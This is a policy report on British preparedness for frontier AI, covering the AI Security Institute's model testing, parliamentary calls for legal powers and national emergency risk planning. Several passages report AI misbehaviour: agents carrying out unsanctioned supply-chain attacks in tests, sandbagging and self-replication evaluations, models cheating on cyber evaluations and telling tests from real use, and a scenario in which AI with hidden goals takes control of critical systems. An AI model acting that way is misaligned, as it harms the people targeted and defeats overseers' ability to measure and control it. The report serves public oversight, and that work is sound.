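# How national governments prepare for frontier AI: policy development, public participation and unaddressed risks

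## What governments are preparing for and the tools they have

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write text and code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. Preparedness is a government's ability to foresee, prevent, detect and respond to harm from frontier AI.

The definition of frontier AI changes as the technology advances. When the UK government set the scope of the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, it described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses nearly the same wording and also includes narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

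By autumn 2026 these models could work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other organisations rely on. In October AISI examined why another model, Mythos 5, had pursued such an attack during an incident in AISI's own testing, in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AI companies also use AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to members of parliament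 the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

### The four threats

AI-assisted cyberattack is the best-documented threat that governments plan for. Models can find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI. The report, whose evidence stops at December 2025, leaves open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from the technology. In spring 2026, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, the second model to do so.

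Biological misuse means using a model to help turn a pathogen into a weapon. Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It is harder to judge how much the need for materials still holds people back. The safeguards are also limited, especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In October 2026 AISI tested whether filtering the training data makes open-weight protein models safer. It did, but someone may be able to undo the effect by training the model further.

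Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. Ten months ago, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. In the incident in AISI's tests, agents took actions their operators had not sanctioned, but the incident does not show that people were unable to stop them. Prime Minister Burnham has called for nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

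Governments have said less officially about concentration of power than about other AI risks. The Bletchley signatories named cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of control, but not concentration of power. Much of the reasoning about it comes from think tanks. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues that the public should know who has access to AI capabilities such as hacking and military strategy, because these could help individuals consolidate power. *AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes an economic route in which high training costs shut out new competitors and a few firms control the strongest systems, which lets them restrict access or extract concessions. A government can counter dominant firms by supporting alternatives, but it is less certain to stop a small group from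 using AI to seize power, because that group may be inside the government.

### The tools

A national government has six main tools. The broadest is a strategy, a document that sets goals and divides the work among ministries. A strategy can commit several ministries to the same priority, such as more computing capacity, but it cannot oblige a company to do anything.

Governments can consult the public before they decide on a policy. Anyone can respond to an open consultation, so officials may learn of objections they had missed, but they cannot learn what the population as a whole thinks because respondents select themselves. A citizens' assembly gives a better indication because its members are chosen by lottery to reflect the population. They hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations, which the government is free to ignore.

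Testing institutes examine models for dangerous capabilities. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Developers can therefore withdraw access. In return for access, the state can offer testing that draws on information companies lack. CSET gives the example of the American national laboratories and CAISI, the federal testing centre, which use classified data to assess what models know about chemical and biological weapons.

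With a law, a government can demand documents, impose fines or stop a release without relying on developers' goodwill. But it is hard to write rules that will still fit the technology when they take effect. Some legislators attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model's results by giving it more computation when it is used, which such a threshold does not count.

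An emergency plan specifies who acts in a crisis. Officials can use it to put one ministry in charge when an attack spreads from the power grid to hospitals, but no plan can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In the United States, CSET would have the Department of Homeland Security lead, which already coordinates the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure. CSET says the department and those agencies first need more expertise in AI.

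Governments can also fund researchers and computing time, though this does not get them information that a company refuses to share. The sums are small compared with what the industry spends. The Alignment Project, a funding coalition that AISI announced, had raised £27 million by February 2026, when it presented its first 60 research projects on making AI systems behave as intended. Developing a single leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A lack of expert staff may limit governments more than a lack of money. CFG wants governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay because, it argues, none of its other recommendations will work without technical knowledge inside the state. Other tools also depend on this expertise, since a legal duty to submit test results achieves little if no official can interpret them.

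### Why frontier AI is hard to prepare for

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Officials who used the November estimate to plan a bill that takes two years would have expected tasks to become 8 times as long before it took effect, but at the faster rate they would become about 34 times as long. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, although AISI could not say whether this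 was a new trend. The estimates are based on a narrow set of tasks and do not measure AI progress in general.

Even the people whose job is to inform governments struggle to keep up with AI. In 2025 the leaders of the International AI Safety Report began issuing updates between editions. They explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, that one report a year could not capture the pace of change.

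Private firms also hold most of the relevant knowledge. Governments funded and helped develop many earlier technologies, so they understood them from the inside, but CSET writes that frontier AI is relatively opaque to the US government. A developer knows what data it used, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did in internal tests. It may withhold this information for legitimate reasons, such as security or intellectual property, or to hide a questionable practice. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell, and that few outsiders could afford to rebuild a model to check a claim about it.

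Access to a model helps, but a government can test one in its own laboratory and still misjudge what it can do. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

For most governments, the developers are also foreign. Of the notable models released in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to figures reproduced by Bengio and colleagues. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to CFG. A government outside the United States and China can set conditions for selling a model in its own market, but a firm may move to escape strict rules, and harm can still cross the border.

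Open-weight models further weaken national control. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. If the current lag holds, a government that agrees with the leading companies to restrict a dangerous cyber capability has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar capability.

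Finally, the experts disagree about what is coming. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. In its letter to Burnham, AISI called it highly uncertain whether AI could come to build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. CFG considers five futures: progress levels off; a few firms dominate; the United States and China race each other; an accident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads to international agreement; or AI systems fully automate their own research. A measure that is essential in one of these futures can do damage in another, so a government that relies on a single forecast may be unprepared.

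From a longlist of more than forty measures, CFG picks twenty that would be useful in all five scenarios. This approach is sensible for investment and staffing but less helpful for emergency planning, because it gives lower priority to measures that fit only one scenario, as preparations for an extreme event often do.

Waiting for experts to agree also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. A United Nations scientific panel came to the same view in July 2026, warning in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

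### A common starting point, and four questions

On 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England. In the Bletchley Declaration, they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to build a common body of evidence. A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, also backed joint work with AI companies on testing new models (UK government, 2023). Britain founded its institute that month, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies.

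The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report. According to its second edition, published in February 2026, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing their models' risks, but most such efforts were still voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make them legal requirements. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, said in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) that the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "remains a critical challenge".

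The Bletchley signatories left each country to write its own policy, and the results differ so much in form that a comparison has to put the same four questions to each of them:

- How did the government make the policy? An executive order can take effect in weeks and disappear with the next leader, while a statute takes longer and is harder to undo.
- Whom did it hear? The answer may be companies, scientists, organised interests, a cross-section of the public or nobody outside the ministry.
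- What money and which institution stand behind it? A duty that no body has the staff to enforce exists mainly on paper.
- What does it leave out? A government may plan carefully for cyberattacks and have nothing ready for a loss of control, or have a testing institute and no plan for the day a test reveals something dangerous.

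## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing without legal powers

Britain built its preparations for frontier AI around a research organisation inside the government, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, out of a taskforce his government had launched earlier that year with £100 million. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said in an interview quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

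Sunak did not need an act of Parliament to set AISI up, so it could start work quickly. Ministers can also redirect it without one, and on 14 February 2025 the science department renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, the government promised that the institute would test both open and closed models, wherever they came from, and share its research with allies. It also warned in the statement that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control stayed on the agenda.

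Some critics thought AISI's new name signalled a closer relationship with the military. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, pointed in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* to AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the models' security weaknesses made such uses a threat to national security.

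### Money and people

The latest Budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This is on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The announcement doesn't say how the money is divided, so AISI's share is unclear. AISI also funds outside research, and earlier reported having more than £15 million in grant funding.

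The AI Security Institute says it is designed "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of a private company. Its early leaders came from intelligence and AI policy. Adam Beaumont, an interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are now the institute's directors.

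AISI pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. This is some evidence against CFG's view that governments must nearly match industry pay. Researchers probably join partly to study the most advanced models before anyone else outside the companies can use them. If so, a long loss of access to models would deprive AISI of researchers as well as information.

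### How a pre-release test works

The developer decides whether to give the institute a model to test, and how long before release.

AISI's researchers then test the model's capabilities, meaning what it could do for someone trying to cause harm, such as breaking into a computer network. They attack the model to see whether they can get round its safeguards, the barriers that developers add so that it refuses dangerous requests. AISI also tests for abilities that a model would need to evade human control. One is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. Another is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms so that its testers underrate it.

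AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Using the same software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test, provided both have access to the model.

AISI uses its test results to work with developers on improving their models' security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release testing has identified dozens of vulnerabilities. It also informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments about new capabilities. The Star reports that AISI publishes its research and works with the national security agencies to prepare for emerging threats.

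If the developer and AISI disagree about how dangerous the model is, the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead. AISI can warn ministers, but they have no power to stop the release either. AISI could also publish its concerns, but the company might then refuse it access to its next model.

### What the tests have found

Models succeeded on 5% of AISI's self-replication evaluations in 2023 and on 60% in 2025, according to its trends report of December 2025. Models could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, when AISI's researchers told them to. AISI had seen no model try to do either spontaneously, so these results measure ability, not inclination. The report predates the incident with Mythos 5.

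The findings on safeguards are clearer. Some models resisted attack much better than others, but AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. A government that waited for a model without weaknesses would therefore never approve one. In Britain, the developer decides how much weakness is acceptable.

In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially more capable of cyber offence than any model it had tested before. The government wrote an open letter to business leaders about the growing threat, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), and the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, urged organisations to raise their standards. The British system worked as intended here, in that an institute inside the state recognised a new capability and the government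 told the people at risk, though it could only warn them.

Such findings also depend on the tester's computing budget. A larger budget lets an AI agent try more approaches and pursue each one further. If the budget runs out before the agent completes a long attack, the tester records a failure. In July 2026 AISI warned in a research briefing that developers and policymakers who rely on low-budget tests may underestimate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI said this could distort decisions about whether to release a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

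The warning also applies to AISI's own work. A model may score low only because the testing budget ran out, and a well-funded attacker can keep going. Legal access to a model would not help much if the state could not afford to test it properly.

### Seventeen days without access

AISI depends on goodwill for its access to new models. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI regained access after 17 days.

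In the same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security.

The interruption was short, but a model can go on sale within 17 days. It also exposed a weakness that British legislation could only partly fix. A legal right of access would give AISI more power over a company that was merely reluctant to grant it. But if the US government had told an American company to wait, the company would have to defy one government or the other, and the US has far more power over it than Britain does. Britain's strongest sanction would be to keep the model off the British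 market, but criminals elsewhere could still use it against British targets.

### The committee's ten gaps

The fullest case for legal powers comes from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Its inquiry opened on 13 October 2026 with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. The members put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). All the witnesses appeared as insiders or specialists, not as members of the general public.

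The result was the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The members praise AISI's work as invaluable but observe that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. They identify ten gaps:

1. The government has not defined which harms are acceptable or how much risk a model may carry.
2. No public body has a statutory power to obtain a model.
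3. Nobody independently verifies what developers claim about safety.
4. Controls are too weak on how developers train a model, contain it and use it internally before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse.
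9. People who suffer harm lack adequate ways to hold someone liable and obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Much of the list concerns what happens before or after a test, so even perfect testing by AISI would leave most of the gaps unaddressed. The fourth gap is the hardest for AISI to work around. A developer can use a model internally for months, including to build its successor, before offering it to anyone outside. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm during that period.

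The first gap, the lack of a threshold, may be the hardest to close. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), points out that researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. But without a threshold the other powers would be difficult to use, because a minister with the power to halt a release would need to know which test result justified doing so, and a developer would want to know in advance.

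The committee suggests that five approaches may be needed together. Targeted laws would address known risks, while a general duty on developers to prevent harm could cover risks that no law specifies. A framework of digital rights would give people protections and remedies, and new criminal offences would punish those who misuse models. The fifth approach is international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. British law alone is not enough because, as the members note, most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

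The committee presents regulation as a condition of growth. It cites estimates that AI could raise annual growth in British labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth up to £38 billion in additional output a year, and argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. The argument is plausible, but the estimates do not show how much a safety law would increase trust or adoption.

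Another parliamentary committee had already called for an AI bill. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses, recommended a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee based its case on human rights, such as a person's right to know when AI plays a part in a decision about them, and wanted the law to cover the whole supply chain. A bill that broad would take longer to draft than one limited to the few companies at the frontier.

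### What voluntary cooperation buys

The argument for leaving AISI as it is starts with its success, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself attributes to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. The Committee wants the government to protect both. A company that shares a model by choice can offer more than a law would require, such as an unfinished version or its engineers' time. If sharing the model could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably limit what it shared to what the law required. Some researchers who join a laboratory might also not want to work for an inspectorate.

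This is a good reason not to turn AISI into a regulator, but a weaker reason to have no regulator at all. Parliament could give the powers to a separate body and leave AISI to do research. The new body would need AISI's expertise to interpret test results, though, and developers would soon ask how much of what they told one body was shared with the other. Some of the ten gaps do not involve AISI's relations with companies. Protecting whistleblowers, for example, would not require anyone to hand over a model.

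The record of voluntary cooperation also does not cover the situations that worry the committee most. Goodwill does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company assess a risk differently. A company has least reason to cooperate when the facts would embarrass it or delay a valuable product. After an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a letter to ministers published by UK Parliament asked what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

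Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce the dependence on goodwill in another way, by having AISI rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. The industry already accounts for 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, and a government roadmap estimated that it could reach nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI could help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those that meet them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research on ways to verify what an AI developer or agent has done, and think AISI could act as a neutral intermediary because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

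This would keep AISI useful if a developer or the White House cut off access again. But the government would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do, because private assurance firms need a developer's permission just as AISI does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn that AISI would stretch its staff if it became a research funder, although it already gives grants and helped to launch the Alignment Project.

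### Scrutiny by Parliament

No statute defines AISI's duties, so parliamentary scrutiny is one of the few outside checks on how it performs them. That scrutiny worked badly in the summer of 2026. The Business and Trade Committee, which later wrote *Guardrails for growth* under a different name, asked in July to meet AISI. On 7 September its chair complained to Henry de Zoete that a reply had taken almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The date AISI then proposed fell in the party conference recess, when members would be away.

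Byrne wrote, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," and asked for an answer by 15 September. The members had wanted to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce and described the meeting as central to their evidence. AISI appeared before them on 13 October, about three months after the original request.

The delay may have been just poor administration at a busy organisation. But MPs depend on AISI for an independent view of what companies tell them, and no other British public body had comparable access to unreleased models. That gives Parliament a reason to include a duty to report to MPs in any law that gives AISI or a new regulator legal powers.

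### The letter to Andy Burnham

On Friday 27 November 2026, attackers struck the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham told MPs the following Monday that officials had followed a rehearsed plan and taken services offline as a precaution, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Regular payments continued, and there was no evidence at that point that anyone had taken personal data. Burnham called the attack AI-enabled because of the speed and nature of the activity, but the investigation was still under way.

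The attack was part of a wider rise in AI-assisted attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An increase that large in one month is hard to explain only by victims and investigators getting better at recognising AI.

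De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on the Sunday after the attack, and he had their four-page letter published the next day. It is mainly about a more distant danger than cyberattack. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

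The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains the reasoning. AI agents at the leading companies already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. As AI becomes more capable, it can do more of the research that improves it further. If this loop speeds up, new capabilities could arrive faster than anyone can measure them or develop safeguards. Each generation of AI would also have more influence over the design of the next. AISI notes that progress could also slow.

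The directors wrote in their letter that nobody has good evidence that safety techniques will work on stronger systems, though they did not claim that the techniques will fail. The lack of evidence is still a problem for governments, because companies will build the stronger systems with or without it. It also limits what AISI can offer. Its tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but a good result on today's model is weak evidence that its successor will be safe.

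In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning. He said that the risks had grown, that testing was not enough and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). Better defences would help against attacks like the one on the DWP, but would do much less about a system that its own developer could not control.

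### A G20 agreement, and no AI bill yet

Burnham responded with an international plan. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and quick to report incidents.
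- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

Byrne noted that Burnham had taken up many of the principles in *Guardrails for growth*. The overlap is clearest on independent verification and incident reporting. The four guardrails include no power to obtain a model or stop its release, and they do not cover liability or whistleblowers. Britain could legislate on these matters without waiting for the other members.

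The timetable is another difficulty, because the leaders' summit is not until November 2027. The Straits Times reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long to act. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, that any agreement also needs the United States and China. The September dispute over access suggests that Washington does not always want Britain to see American models first. A G20 compact would not be legally binding either. The Commons committee has begun taking evidence on a global convention, which could be binding, but countries usually take years to negotiate and ratify one.

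The domestic legislation that Burnham promised on 30 November was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines. It is still undecided whether the rules should also apply to government services, such as those of the Department for Work and Pensions, and the government plans an amendment committing it to a review. Burnham has separately ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and a National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December.

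The bill focuses on the organisations that attackers target. It would help officials learn of an attack on a hospital, but it would not require AI developers to report that a model had escaped its test environment. Burnham's announcement included no bill on frontier AI. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can refuse.

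## Britain's emergency planning: risk registers, scenarios and response capabilities

The officials who took the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline in November 2026 had a rehearsed plan. Britain decides which emergencies need such plans through the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that compares dangers as different as floods and armed attack. The public version is a risk register, a list of national emergencies ranked by likelihood and impact. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It includes many kinds of cyberattack, but the government treats AI itself as a slow-moving trend and plans for it separately.

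### How officials rank emergencies

Each risk belongs to a lead government department, whose officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that they consider plausible. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a House of Lords committee report from December 2021, describes the scenario as a subjective judgement that falls between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Experts from government, industry, charities and universities then challenge the scenario. The general public takes no part in scoring the risks.

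The UK government gives each scenario two scores from 1 to 5, using the scales in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For likelihood, 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2 to 1%, 3 means 1 to 5%, 4 means 5 to 25% and 5 means more than 25%. Officials estimate this chance over two years for malicious risks, because attackers change their plans quickly, and over five years for accidents and natural hazards. The impact score runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. A new pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power cut also scores 5 for impact but is less likely.

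Adding a risk to the risk register leads to practical work. For every catastrophic risk, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, has written a plan that indicates when it should take over the response, according to the UK government's reply to the public inquiry into COVID-19. No department has to write a scenario or defend a score for a danger that isn't on the register.

Even listing a risk in a risk register does not guarantee a good plan for it. In 2021 the Lords committee found that the Cabinet Office's emergency planners had no power to audit what departments had prepared. The government has since promised independent panels to examine its readiness for the most serious emergencies, and it ran a pilot in December 2025.

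### Why a sudden AI crisis is missing

Critics often blame the risk assessment's short horizon, which has changed several times. An early version looked 20 years ahead, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, but by 2019 officials considered only the next two years. They could leave out a danger they expected in the third year even if preparing for it would take five years. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that the 2023 edition extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks.

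An unintended loss of human control over an AI system would presumably count as non-malicious, so officials could now consider one that might happen as late as 2031. The two-year limit still applies when someone deliberately uses AI to attack a water system or build a biological weapon.

An emergency also had to be likely enough. Under an earlier version of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For an attack, they could instead show that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. The government's 2026 description of its method does not mention this minimum probability.

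Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the floor and the two-year horizon exclude the kind of novel, uncertain risk that advanced AI poses. But the floor, a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, is very low. It is equivalent to about 0.005% over five years, one fortieth of the lowest likelihood band's upper limit of 0.2%. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts now put AI risks well above the floor.

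Officials can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river measurements, but they have no comparable record of AI systems escaping control. A department that requires good evidence for its estimate may therefore leave the risk out of its register, even if the true chance is high.

How the government classifies AI matters more than the register's time horizon or minimum threshold. The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, as climate change does. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks. Departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, so AI enters the register indirectly, for example as a factor that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

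This works for gradual changes such as people's growing dependence on AI. But if a model copied itself to rented servers over a weekend, officials would need to respond within hours. China has brought AI into its national emergency system.

The government could have changed the classification in July 2026, when it added seven risks to the register, including interference in the democratic process and a range of cyber threats (Defence Online, 2026). None of the seven was an AI system acting against human intent. A parliamentarian had asked in February whether the next edition would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk and that the science department had loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

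The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked which mechanisms coordinated the departments' preparations for such a scenario. In his answer, also published by Parallel Parliament, he cited AISI's research and its grants for outside scientists but named no coordinating mechanism. Ministers have not said who would manage the emergency that officials have imagined.

### The pandemic Britain planned for

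Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020. Planners concentrated on it because, as the Cabinet Office explains, any new respiratory disease is likely to resemble influenza in some ways, such as spreading quickly between people in close contact. They assumed that a plan for influenza would mostly work for such diseases too.

Before COVID-19, they also expected much less harm from a coronavirus pandemic, which they thought might cause up to 100 deaths. By January 2023, about 211,000 people had died, according to a Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023). Mengesha and colleagues point out that the plans did not account for people without symptoms passing the virus on.

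The register ranked a pandemic correctly, so this doesn't show that ranking emergencies is useless. The planners' mistake was to prepare for one kind of pandemic and underestimate another by a factor of more than 2,000. They would not have learned from a better estimate of the chance of a pandemic that people without symptoms could spread the disease.

Simply adding AI to the register could therefore repeat the error. If officials chose a model attacking the power grid as their single worst case, they might train engineers to restore electricity but still have no way to reach the company renting servers to the model. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the Lords committee that Britain was weakest at "flexible responses that do not depend on having guessed what will happen".

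The government has learned part of this lesson. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, and it has held the largest pandemic exercise in British history. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials are also reviewing how the NSRA could consider several scenarios for each risk. Any changes will take effect from 2027.

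### Five worlds without probabilities

Another part of the government already uses several scenarios for AI. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, worked with AISI and the science department on *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of possible futures published in June. It updates a 2023 set, for which more than 70 experts gave their views.

The researchers started from six questions whose answers would matter a great deal and which nobody can answer yet. They concern how capable AI becomes, who has access to the best models, whether AI stays secure and controllable, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. For each question they defined a scale from 1 to 5. They then combined the answers into five consistent worlds:

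| World | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Security measures contain most harms, and the economy gains little |
| Open Frontier | Much the same as in Slow Burn | Open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, and misuse spreads faster than defences |
| Augmented Growth | Able to do most of a remote worker's tasks | People still supervise most work, and allies share safety standards |
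| Transformation Economy | Much the same as in Augmented Growth, from 2029 | AI is generally safe but replaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks, from 2029 | The United States and China race, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

Severe loss of control is the central danger in the Take-Off scenario, but rogue systems also appear in Open Frontier, where AI progress slows. A minister who expects slow progress therefore still has a reason to prepare for rogue systems. In November, AISI's directors told the prime minister that AI improving itself without people had come much closer, which makes Take-Off harder to dismiss as remote.

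The researchers deliberately gave no likelihoods. They argue that more data or better calculations cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. But the government's emergency planners need a probability before they can rank a risk, and its science advisers decline to give one for an AI future.

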